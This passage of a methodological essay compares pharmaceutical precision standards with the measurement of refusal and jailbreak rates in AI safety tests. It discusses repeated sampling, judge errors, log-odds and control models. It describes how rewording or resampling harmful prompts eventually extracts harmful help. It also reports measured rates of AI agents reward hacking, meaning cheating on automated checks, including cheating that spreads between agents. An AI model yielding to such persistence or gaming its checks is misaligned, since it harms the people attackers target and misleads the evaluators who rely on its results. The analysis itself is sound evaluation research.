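*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) tested four newer models on 110 ordinary office tasks, each with a hidden hazard. In one task, the agent has to schedule a meeting about an employee's departure without revealing the departure in a shared calendar. Each model tried each task five times, and stopping to ask the user counted as safe. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%.

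DeepSeek was safe at least once on 51.8% of the tasks, so its behaviour changed between attempts on about 43% of them. Gemini was safe at least once on only 46.4%. Gemini is therefore the better choice for a company that needs safe behaviour every time, even though DeepSeek was safe at least once on more tasks. The rates don't represent normal office work, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about two-thirds of the time. Their judge's verdict matched that of the majority of human reviewers on only 90% of the 300 attempts checked, and one false alarm in five attempts is enough to fail a task.

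Size alone does not seem to make models more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on web research and customer service tasks, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. The tests measured whether the agent succeeded, though, and the pattern may not hold for refusals.

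*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), the closest equivalent of Larsen's test on larger models, varied the wording of prompts instead of the seed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused over 94% of reworded harmful prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one rewording that the model did not refuse. Requests for text such as ransom notes were among those refused least consistently, while requests for working malware were always refused.

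*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reran 60 agent safety cases, two from each of 30 categories, and found that the overall attack success rate was fairly stable over three runs. But the number of successful attacks changed between runs in 14 of the 30 categories. The total can stay steady even when many individual results change, because a new failure on one case can offset a new refusal on another.

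### What an average leaves out

If a request has a probability $p$ of obtaining harmful help on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If attempts are independent, a request that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 95% in 150. A test with one response per prompt would most likely record a refusal.

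The average across many requests doesn't reveal this risk, because very different models can have the same average. For example, three hypothetical models could each receive the same 200 harmful requests and help with 13 of them in a typical run. The second model has the same probabilities as the earlier example in which the RSD was 10.9%.

| How the model responds | Harmful help in one run | RSD between runs | Requests that succeed at least once in 50 attempts |
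|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps with 13 requests, never with the rest | 6.5% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Always helps with 9, helps half the time with 8, never with the rest | 6.5% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Helps with every request 6.5% of the time | 6.5% | 27% | 97% |

A persistent attacker could get almost anything from the third model. Under a 15% limit, an evaluator would reject the model's test as imprecise. The evaluator could then average four runs at a time, which would cut the RSD to about 13%, and report the same 6.5% as for the other two. Averaging would remove the warning provided by the large RSD without making the model any safer.

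Real models show a similar effect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models, under many sampling settings. The share of single responses that the judge found harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful response among the 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperature lowered the chance of a harmful response for many prompts and raised it for others from almost zero to a few per cent, and these changes cancelled out in the average. In Larsen's data, too, the mean flip rate was highest at temperature 1, even though the models complied least often there, in 3.0% of responses.

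In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
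| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 look equally safe from one greedy response per request, and Phi-4 looks only slightly safer, but the three differ widely after 10,000 samples per request. With that many samples, however, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. If such errors were equally common for every model and request, their rate could not exceed about one in 50,000 without pushing Olmo above its 17.9%, and that rate would explain only a small part of Llama's 74%. The assumption may be wrong, since judges can make more mistakes on one model's style than on another's.

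Nguyen and colleagues found that measured success rates can depend heavily on the judge. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at temperature 0.8. None of these requests had succeeded in their tests with one response per request. After 100 attempts, the share with at least one success was 100% when judged by a check for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%. The phrase check counted incoherent text as a success because it contained no refusal. Repetition exposed harmful answers, but perhaps for fewer than half of the requests.

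Brute-force sampling on this scale is expensive. Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method that uses an unsafe version of the model, which they create by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from this version and correct for its greater willingness to help:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

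Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds response $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, $p_{\text{target}}$ is the probability that the original model would write that response, and $q$ is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/1,000. This method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give.

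The case is stronger when someone can keep trying. For ordinary traffic, a developer often needs only the average rate of harmful responses. If a million people each send one request, the expected number of harmful responses is a million times that rate, whether the risk is spread evenly or confined to a few requests. The test prompts would have to resemble the traffic, which is difficult because, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out, test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. An attacker who needs one set of instructions can try again after each refusal and loses only time. Among Larsen's 454 pairs of prompt and model with at least one direct answer in 20 runs, the median expected number of tries to get one was two.

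An evaluator who reports success over repeated attempts has to choose the number of attempts, and a developer could choose one that makes its model look safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing several attempt budgets before the evaluation and reporting the success rate at each, along with the rate per attempt. It also cautions that the simple formula for success over repeated attempts holds only when the attempts are independent. Near-copies of one failed prompt may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

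### Powder and tablets

Chemists test variation in the method separately from variation in the product. The chemist who measured the 250 mg tablets ground them up and mixed the powder first, so the RSD of 0.60% describes only the method. If half the tablets had contained 150 mg and the other half 350 mg, the powder and the RSD would have been the same. But patients swallow single tablets, so drug makers also have to test content uniformity, which is how much the drug content varies from tablet to tablet.

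The American rule is in USP's *Uniformity of Dosage Units* (2023), a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia that matches the European and Japanese rules in most respects. The laboratory measures 10 tablets one at a time, although for some products it may weigh them instead, and calculates an acceptance value:

$$\text{AV} = |M-\bar{X}| + ks$$

$\bar{X}$ is the mean content as a percentage of the amount on the label, $s$ is the standard deviation and $k$ is 2.4. For a product with a target of 100% of the label amount, the reference value $M$ equals the mean if the mean is between 98.5% and 101.5%, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. The batch passes if the acceptance value is 15 or less. If it is higher, the laboratory measures 20 more tablets and recalculates with all 30, using a $k$ of 2.0. The batch then passes if the new value is 15 or less and every tablet is within 75% to 125%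 of $M$.

Ten tablets whose mean is on target can pass with a standard deviation of up to 6.25% of the label amount (15/2.4), about three times the customary 2% limit for repeated assays. A tablet maker therefore can't use a precise method to excuse uneven tablets, or uniform tablets to excuse an imprecise method.

A worked example in USP's *FAQs* shows why the rule also limits individual tablets. Thirty tablets have a mean content of 98.31% of the label amount and a standard deviation of 7.38%, which gives an acceptance value of 14.94, just inside the limit. But one tablet contains 73.80%, below the minimum of 73.875%, so the batch fails. OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test applies a similarly strict standard to a single failure.

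In this comparison, each response is a tablet and the judge is the assay. A rerun with a new seed resembles a repeatability test because the evaluator changes nothing else, but it produces a new response, which is like taking another tablet from the batch. The spread between runs therefore combines the judge's scatter with the model's own variation. To measure the judge's repeatability alone, the evaluator would have to submit the same saved response to the judge several times. This is easier for AI evaluators than for chemists, because a response can be copied exactly, whereas measuring a tablet usually destroys it.

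The comparison also shows that a few clean runs prove little. *Standard Practice for Demonstrating Capability to Comply with the Test for Uniformity* warns that passing the tablet test once gives no statistical assurance about the batch. If a model refuses a prompt in five out of five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often it complies with that prompt is 45%. After 50 refusals in 50 runs, the bound is still about 6%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful responses at every temperature it tested and concluded that three or fewer samples cannot show that a model is free of failures.

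### Measuring the method first

A chemist could agree that variation in a model matters but object that nobody can report it without knowing how much the method itself varies. The content uniformity test works because the assay is precise. If tablets vary by 5% and the assay by 0.6%, the combined spread is √(5² + 0.6²), or 5.04%, so the laboratory can attribute almost all of it to the tablets. With a judge that mislabels one response in 100, an evaluator can't be similarly sure that the variation comes from the model.

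Chemists face a harder version of this problem when they prepare samples for proficiency tests, because every laboratory has to receive practically the same material. The usual check, according to *A new test for ‘sufficient homogeneity’* (2001), is to analyse several portions in duplicate. Differences between duplicates of one portion reveal the method's scatter, and the analyst can subtract it from the differences between portions. In an example from AAFCO, an American association of animal feed regulators, a laboratory measured the moisture in 10 units twice each. The method's RSD was 1.19%, and the averages for the 10 units had an RSD of 1.48%. Averaging two measurements halves the method's variance, so the variation between the units themselves is

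$$\sqrt{1.48^2 - \frac{1.19^2}{2}} \approx 1.2\%$$

AAFCO advises laboratories to use a very precise method for this check, which is good advice because a noisy method can hide real variation as well as create the appearance of it. *A critical view at the ISO 13528 and IUPAC's harmonized protocol approach* (2020) examined cases in which both the method's scatter and the real variation between units were at the limits that the protocols allow. The calculated variation was exactly zero in 21.4% of these cases.

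For a refusal test, the equivalent would be to label every saved response at least twice and compare the rate of disagreement between labels with the rate of flips between runs. Larsen's check on identical responses is an accidental version of this. It supports the claim that Llama 3.1 8B is really unstable, because the model's flip rate was about six times what the judge's inconsistency would produce, but it leaves the claim uncertain for Qwen 2.5. The reply therefore limits the position but doesn't refute it.

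Deciding whether variation between runs belongs to the test method can be harder than measuring it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran the same prompts with greedy decoding and found that between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts changed. It treats this as a "measured resolution floor", below which a difference between models may mean nothing. But the changes began with rounding on the server, and deployed models run on servers that round in the same way. An evaluator comparing two models can reasonably treat such changes as noise, but one estimating how often a customer will receive harmful help should count them.

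Repeated labelling also misses errors that a judge makes consistently, like those of Kadadekar's scorer, which mistook some reworded refusals for compliance. A judge with that fault could mislabel the same text the same way every time, and so look perfectly repeatable, yet record a flip whenever the model phrased its refusal differently. Someone has to read a sample of the flips to catch this.

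## Whether relative standard deviation suits refusal and attack success rates

A tablet assay measures an amount, such as 248.1 or 251.0 mg, while a refusal or jailbreak test gives a yes or no for each response, and the evaluator reports the results as a rate. The relative standard deviation (RSD) behaves differently for rates because their scatter depends mainly on the size of the rate and the number of responses, and much less on the quality of the method.

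### The RSD of a rate

Suppose a model gives harmful help with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. Each trial has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the number of harmful responses has a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $n$ gives the attack success rate and divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard deviation of the rate is therefore $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and dividing this by the mean, $p$, gives

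$$\text{RSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

With 500 trials and an attack success rate of 2%, the standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points and the RSD is 31%. If the evaluator reports the same data as a refusal rate of 98%, the standard deviation does not change, but the RSD is 0.64%. The test would therefore meet a 1% RSD limit if the evaluator reported refusals, but fail even a 30% limit if the evaluator reported successful attacks.

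With 500 independent trials, GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks would have an RSD of 1.4%, while the equivalent 8.5% attack success rate would have an RSD of 14.7%.

An evaluator who knows the rate and the number of independent trials can calculate the RSD without repeating the test, because the formula has no term for the judge, the software or the evaluator's care. A chemist has to measure the tablet assay's RSD of 0.60%, since a worse balance or a careless analyst could have made it 6%. Repeating the safety test is still useful for checking whether its results vary as the formula predicts.

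A limit on the RSD of a rate is therefore mostly a rule about sample size. To keep the RSD at or below a limit $L$, the evaluator needs $n = (1-p)/(pL^2)$ trials. A 15% limit leads to these numbers:

| Attack success rate | Independent trials needed | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 22 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| 2% | 2,178 | 44 |
| 1% | 4,400 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 44,400 | 44 |

When failures are rare, the RSD is roughly one divided by the square root of their expected number, so a 15% limit requires about 44 failures. With 500 trials, any model that fails less than 8.2% of the time would have an RSD above 15%. If a developer lowered its model's attack success rate from 10% to 2%, the RSD would rise from 13% to 31%, and the safer model would fail the 15% limit that the earlier version had met. For a model that never failed, the RSD would be undefined, because the standard deviation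 and the mean would both be zero.

### Rerunning the same prompts

Evaluators usually rerun a fixed set of prompts, and the model doesn't have the same probability of failing on each. In that case the variance of the number of failures is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability for prompt $i$. Three sets of 500 prompts with the same average of 2% can have very different RSDs:

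| Probability of harmful help | Standard deviation of the number of failures | RSD between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for every prompt | √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 3.13 | 31% |
| 0.5 for 20 prompts, zero for 480 | √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.24 | 22% |
| 1 for 10 prompts, zero for 490 | 0 | 0% |

The relation between these figures and the simple formula is exact. If $N$ is the number of prompts and $\bar{p}$ the average probability, then

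$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = N\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The first term on the right is the variance under the simple formula, and the second is never negative. Differences between prompts can therefore only reduce the scatter between reruns. For the set with 20 uncertain prompts, they reduce the variance from 9.8 to 5. If the responses are independent, the simple formula gives the largest RSD that reruns should have on average. A low RSD can mean that the model fails on the same prompts every time.

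Scatter can exceed that ceiling only if responses influence each other or share a cause, such as a judge that changes between runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives an example in which agents can see each other's work. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If 500 agents worked in teams of four, and either all members of a team cheated or none did, the test would contain only 125 independent trials. At a cheating rate of 2%, the RSD would be 63% instead of 31%.

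Human attackers can also produce clustered results. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the RSD would be about 0.25%. But all the successes came from 1,179 people, an average of 133 each, and someone who finds a working attack can use it again. If each person's successes either all happened or none did, the RSD would be at least 2.9%, more than ten times as large.

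### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Rates vary so much across current models that a single RSD limit would treat the models very unequally. In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists others from the same test, up to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows what the simple formula predicts for five of these rates, assuming 500 independent runs per model, a number chosen only for comparison.

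| Model | Cheating rate | Standard deviation, in points | RSD | Runs needed for an RSD of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.40 | 50% | 5,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 0.89 | 22% | 1,040 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.21 | 15.2% | 512 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2.24 | 4.4% | 43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 2.16 | 3.4% | 27 |

The RSD for Astra is about fourteen times that for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an evaluator would need about 200 times as many runs to certify Astra's result. Only the two models that cheated most would meet a 15% limit, even though their rates are the least precise of the five in percentage points.

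The actual test was structured differently. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, or 41% of the rate. That far exceeds a 15% limit, but the interval is narrow enough to conclude that Opus 5.5 cheated less than Grok 4.7. A buyer choosing between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon would have more reason to ask for further runs.

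### When the mean is close to zero

The RSD can become very large when most results are zero. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, studied a system in which three AI models rate political statements, see one another's ratings and may then revise their own. The study scored revisions towards the other models as positive and revisions away from them as negative. The system rated each statement five times at a temperature of 0.3. The CV, or RSD, was 224% for a statement about the carbon footprint of electric vehicles. The standard deviation was 0.000 for a statement about social media and young people's mental health.

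The 224% is probably a poor measure of how much the models' behaviour varied. It equals the square root of 5, which is the CV of any five results of which exactly four are zero. If the non-zero result is $x$, the mean is $x/5$ and the standard deviation is $x/\sqrt{5}$, so $x$ cancels out. If only one of the five runs had a revision, the CV would be 224% whether that revision was tiny or large.

The score in this study is not a rate because it can be negative, and its mean could be close to zero even if the models made large revisions in both directions. But a single non-zero result among five runs has the same effect on the RSD of a rate. If a jailbreak test with 500 prompts recorded one success in one run and none in the other four, its RSD would also be 224%, while its standard deviation would be 0.09 percentage points. Dietrich treats the study's results as indications of direction only,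 because no effect of showing the models one another's identities was statistically significant with five runs per statement.

### A limit that depends on the level

Defenders of RSD limits can reply that chemists don't apply the same limit at every level either. The bioanalytical guideline allows 20% instead of 15% at the lowest concentration, and under the Horwitz equation, the allowed RSD doubles with each hundredfold dilution. Chemists also face the problem of complementary percentages. If a substance is 98% pure, an uncertainty of 0.63 percentage points is tiny relative to the purity but large relative to the 2% impurity. They handle this by stating which quantity the limit applies to. A rule for safety evaluations could likewise require evaluators to report failure rates, not refusal rates.

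Relative precision also matters when failures are rare. If a company's model receives a billion requests, a change in the rate of harmful responses from 0.1% to 0.2% means a million more harmful responses. Under a limit of one percentage point, the two rates would count as practically equal. The 2,178 trials needed at a 2% rate may be affordable when a program sends the prompts and another model judges the responses, but they would be expensive if virologists had to write the questions or each trial were a long agent task.

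The reply justifies a limit that depends on the rate, but the chemists' adjustments are much too small for refusal and attack success rates. As the rate falls from 62.8% to 0.8%, the Horwitz equation would let the RSD rise by a factor of slightly less than two, but the simple formula for independent trials predicts a factor of fourteen. Evaluators can calculate the scatter of a count from probability, so they have no reason to borrow the chemists' curve.

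### Scaling the limit or the scatter

An evaluator could replace the fixed limit with one that varies with the rate, following the formula for rates. For example, the limit could be the RSD expected from 500 independent trials, which is 31% at a 2% rate, 13% at 10% and 4.5% at 50%. This would remove the penalty for safer models, but it would also make the RSD almost redundant, because a regulator could simply require 500 independent trials. The number of trials in the formula would also have to stay fixed. If the limit used the evaluator's own number of trials, a test with only 50 prompts could have an RSD of 99% at a 2% rate and still meet the limit.

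Another approach, based on chemists' HorRat, is to divide the observed scatter by the expected scatter. In the earlier example of six runs of 200 harmful requests, which averaged 13 failures, the observed standard deviation is 1.41 and the simple formula predicts 3.49, so the ratio is 0.41. If the responses were independent and every request had the same probability of failure, a ratio above about 1.5 would occur in only 5% of tests with six runs, so it would suggest that something had shifted the results of whole runs.

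A ratio below 1 is harder to interpret. The ratio is 0.41 here because the model responds consistently to most of the requests, and this consistency can hide a fault. Suppose a change in the judge's software also moved each run's total up or down, with a standard deviation of two requests. If the model's own variance is 2, the total variance would be 2 + 4 = 6, and the ratio would be √(6/12.2), or 0.70, which is still below 1.

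The evaluator can avoid this by estimating the expected scatter from the individual prompts. If prompt $i$ produces $L_i$ failures in $R$ runs, the expected variance of the number of failures per run is

$$\hat{V} = \sum_i \frac{L_i(R-L_i)}{R(R-1)}$$

Prompts that always fail or never fail add nothing to the expected standard deviation, which in the example is then about 1.41 instead of 3.49. The faulty judge would raise the ratio to about 1.7, and six runs would exceed the cut-off of 1.5 roughly 60% of the time. The calculation is equivalent to Cochran's Q, a standard statistical test for repeated yes-or-no results on the same items.

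Of the statistics considered here, this ratio comes closest to doing what an RSD does in chemistry, because it can reveal a fault in the method that the sample size does not explain. But it cannot show that a result is precise enough. The expected ratio is 1 for a test with 50 independent trials and for one with 5,000, although the smaller test's standard deviation is ten times as large. A developer could still bring the ratio to zero by fixing the seed.

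### Percentage points and log-odds

An absolute limit, such as a standard deviation of at most one percentage point, gives the same verdict for failures and refusals. It also suits decisions based on a fixed threshold. If a developer has promised to withhold any model with an attack success rate above 7%, an uncertainty of one point means the same thing whether the measured rate is 5% or 6%. The test for uneven tablets similarly expresses the standard deviation as a percentage of the amount on the label, which doesn't change with the measured mean. An evaluator could likewise divide the standard deviation by the release threshold, so 0.63 points would be 9% of a 7% threshold.

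An absolute limit has the weakness of requiring the fewest trials when failures are rarest. At a rate of 0.8%, a limit of one percentage point requires only 80 independent trials, and there is a 53% chance that none of them would fail. The 95% upper bound after 80 trials without a failure is 3.7%, more than four times the true rate. That may be good enough for checking against a 7% threshold, but not for finding out whether a new safeguard has halved a rate of 0.8%.

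Log-odds avoid the difference between failures and refusals while keeping a relative scale. The odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

A failure rate of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and a refusal rate of 98% has log-odds of +3.89. With 500 trials, the standard error is 0.32 for both. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to percentages gives an interval of 1.1% to 3.7% for failures, or 96.3% to 98.9% for refusals. These intervals are equivalent, so it doesn't matter which rate is reported, and neither interval can extend below 0% or above 100%.

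For 500 independent trials, the three measures compare as follows:

| Reported rate | RSD | Standard deviation, in points | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 4.5% | 2.24 | 0.09 |
| 98% | 0.64% | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Using log-odds doesn't reduce the number of trials needed when failures are rare. The standard error of the log-odds equals the RSD of the failure rate divided by $1-p$, so the two are nearly the same at low failure rates. At a rate of 2%, limiting the standard error to 0.15 would require 2,268 trials, slightly more than a 15% limit on the RSD. The log-odds are also infinite when there are no failures. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a failure and half a non-failure to the data, which gives an estimated rate of about 0.1% for 500 trials without a failure. Adding one of each would double the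 estimate to about 0.2%. A one-sided bound is easier to defend in this case, since 500 independent trials without a failure put the rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence.

An interval in percentage points would probably be best for a developer near a release threshold. Comparing rates well below 1% requires a relative scale, and log-odds are better for this than the RSD. The ratio of observed to expected scatter is meant to show whether the judge or the software changed between runs, which neither the interval nor log-odds can show.

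### How chemists validate yes-or-no tests

Chemists and microbiologists have separate methods for evaluating tests that give only a yes-or-no result, such as a dipstick that changes colour if food contains gluten. They estimate the probability of detection, which is the share of positive results at a given concentration. A laboratory tests many portions at several concentrations, including zero, and plots the share of positives against concentration. A useful test is almost never positive when the substance is absent and almost always positive above the concentration that matters.

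Precision then means how closely laboratories agree on the probability of a positive result. *A protocol for the validation of qualitative methods of detection* (2012) proposes estimating this probability with a prediction interval that should contain 95% of laboratories, or 95% of runs within one laboratory. It calculates the interval from the variation seen in the validation study.

Two hypothetical trials show why the average isn't enough. In both trials, ten laboratories each test 20 identical portions, and 150 of the 200 results are positive.

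| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in each laboratory | 14, 16, 15, 13, 17, 14, 16, 15, 12, 18 | 20, 20, 19, 18, 16, 14, 12, 11, 10, 10 |
| Average share of positives | 75% | 75% |
| Observed standard deviation between laboratories | 9.1 points | 20.5 points |
| Standard deviation expected from chance | 9.7 points | 8.9 points |
| Estimated real standard deviation between laboratories | 0 | 18.5 points |

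Chance alone explains the scatter in the first trial. In the second, subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of √(20.5² − 8.9²), or 18.5 points, so the laboratories do differ. The simple formula for the RSD gives 4.1% for both trials because it uses only the average and the total number of results. Ten organisations that ran the same jailbreak test could use the same calculation to check whether their results differed by more than chance.

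*Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), compares five statistical methods for such calculations and illustrates them with real cases. It covers two designs. In the first, each laboratory repeatedly measures one of several nominally identical samples. The second extends this to samples at several levels. Statisticians had already proposed methods for yes-or-no data, but ISO had found no guidance document on them.

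ISO's *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023) measures how much the level of detection, the concentration that a method detects with a specified probability, differs between laboratories. It covers tests for continuous quantities, such as the content of a chemical, and for countable ones, such as copies of RNA. If one laboratory detects a bacterium 95% of the time at three cells per portion and another needs six cells to reach the same rate, their levels of detection differ by a factor of two. This describes the disagreement better than comparing their detection rates at a single concentration, which might both be close to 100%. ISO also calls for an estimate of the uncertainty of the precision figure, because that figure comes from a limited number of results.

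*DLWG Executive Summary* (2006), a working-group summary published by the FDA, recommends testing a qualitative method on food contaminated at levels above and below the method's expected detection limit. If every sample were heavily contaminated, good and mediocre methods could both score 100%, and the laboratories would appear to agree perfectly. A refusal test that contains only blatantly harmful requests has the same problem when almost every model refuses all of them.

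Evaluators could apply this approach directly to judges. For the phishing request, they could write a series of responses ranging from general remarks about bank fraud to a finished email, and have each judge label every response many times. Some judges would start calling the responses harmful earlier in the series than others. The label is also a kind of identification, and LaBudde and Harnly (2012), in *Probability of Identification*, developed a similar model for validating yes-or-no tests that identify plants.

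The approach fits the model under test less well, because an evaluator can't choose how often the model fails. The nearest equivalent to concentration is the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a request that succeeds 2% of the time has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 35 attempts, and one that succeeds 0.8% of the time needs about 87. Two laboratories could compare these numbers as they would compare levels of detection. The numbers would be easier to understand than RSDs, but using them would not save any work, because each attempt still requires a response.

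Yes-or-no data also have a limit that more repetition cannot overcome. In *Validation of qualitative microbiological test methods*, IJzerman-Boon and van den Heuvel show that microbiologists cannot separately estimate the density of bacteria and the probability of detecting a single one. They can estimate only the product of the two. Suppose the number of bacteria per portion follows a Poisson distribution with mean $m$, and the test detects each one with probability $q$. Without false positives, the probability of a positive result is

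$$P = 1-e^{-qm}$$

If portions contain an average of one bacterium, a test that detects every bacterium is positive 63% of the time. A test that detects half of the bacteria is positive equally often if portions contain an average of two. Diluting both samples by half lowers both rates to 39%, so even a series of dilutions can't distinguish the two cases.

A jailbreak test has a similar problem. If a judge never raises false alarms but recognises only 80% of harmful responses, a model that gives harmful help 2.5% of the time will have a measured rate of 2%. A perfect judge would give the same measured rate for a model that gives harmful help 2% of the time. If the trials are independent, the standard deviation and the RSD will also be the same in both cases, however many trials the evaluator runs. To separate the judge's errors from the model's behaviour, the evaluator needs responses whose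 correct labels are known.

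## Whether precision can be certified without a reference material

The lack of reference materials for AI evaluations is a serious problem for measuring bias, but a much smaller one for measuring precision. A laboratory can buy a sample with a certified drug content, but there is no equivalent model known to help with exactly 2% of harmful requests. Critics can cite this difference as an objection to borrowing the chemists' limits.

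A chemist can measure repeatability on any stable, homogeneous sample, certified or not. According to the University of Tartu course, the sample should also resemble the laboratory's usual samples in composition and concentration. Under EMA's text of the ICH guideline, chemists should use "authentic homogeneous samples", or artificially prepared ones if those are unavailable.

Estimating bias does require an accepted value or a substitute for one. ICH describes three ways to check for bias: a laboratory can measure a material of known purity, add a known amount of the substance to a sample (a "spiking" study), or compare its results with those of a second method. Organisers of proficiency tests also use the consensus of many laboratories as a substitute. AI safety evaluators can imitate each of these methods, with varying success.

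### Finding a sample that stays the same

To measure only a judge's repeatability, an evaluator can use saved responses, which are an almost ideal sample because a computer can copy them exactly. To measure the repeatability of the whole test, the evaluator must use the model itself as the sample. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers learned in training), so two laboratories can download the same weights and compare checksums, short codes computed from the files, to confirm that their copies are identical.

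Even so, identical weights don't guarantee identical conditions. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists hardware, cloud hosting and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) among the choices that may change a result. A frozen model's responses can also differ, like tablets in an uneven batch, so an evaluator should expect the number of failures to vary by chance.

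Drug laboratories include control samples in every run, and an evaluator could use a frozen model in the same way. Suppose the frozen model gives harmful help with 60 of 1,000 requests in March and 90 of the same 1,000 in June. If the responses are independent, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of at most about 12 from chance alone. The rise of 30 therefore suggests that the judge, the software or a setting has changed, since the weights haven't.

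An evaluator with only a few runs of each control model can combine them. The Tartu course gives a formula for the pooled standard deviation,

$$s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (n_i-1)\,s_i^2}{\sum_i (n_i-1)}}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the $n_i$ results for sample $i$. Five runs of one model give four degrees of freedom, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.4 times the observed standard deviation. Five runs of each of three models give twelve, and the bound falls to 1.5 times. The course allows pooling only for reasonably similar samples. Control models that fail 2% and 50% of the time wouldn't qualify, because chance alone gives their results different amounts of scatter.

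The control also has to resemble the product. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, government institutes from several countries tested two open models on cybersecurity tasks. Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. An evaluator who used only the second model as a control would have concluded that temperature didn't matter. A small chatbot that refuses in one sentence is probably a poor control for an agent that works through dozens of steps.

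Models that a developer hosts are less stable samples, because the developer can update the model or its filters without announcing it. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) note in *AILUMINATE* that access through a developer's interface lets the developer add safeguards. Six runs in one afternoon can still measure repeatability for that afternoon. If the rate has changed three months later, the evaluator can't tell from the product's results alone whether the product or the test changed. A frozen control helps here too. If its rate holds steady while the product's rate falls, the product has probably changed, although a new version of the judge could cause the same pattern if it scores only the product's style of answer differently.

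### Models that recognise a test

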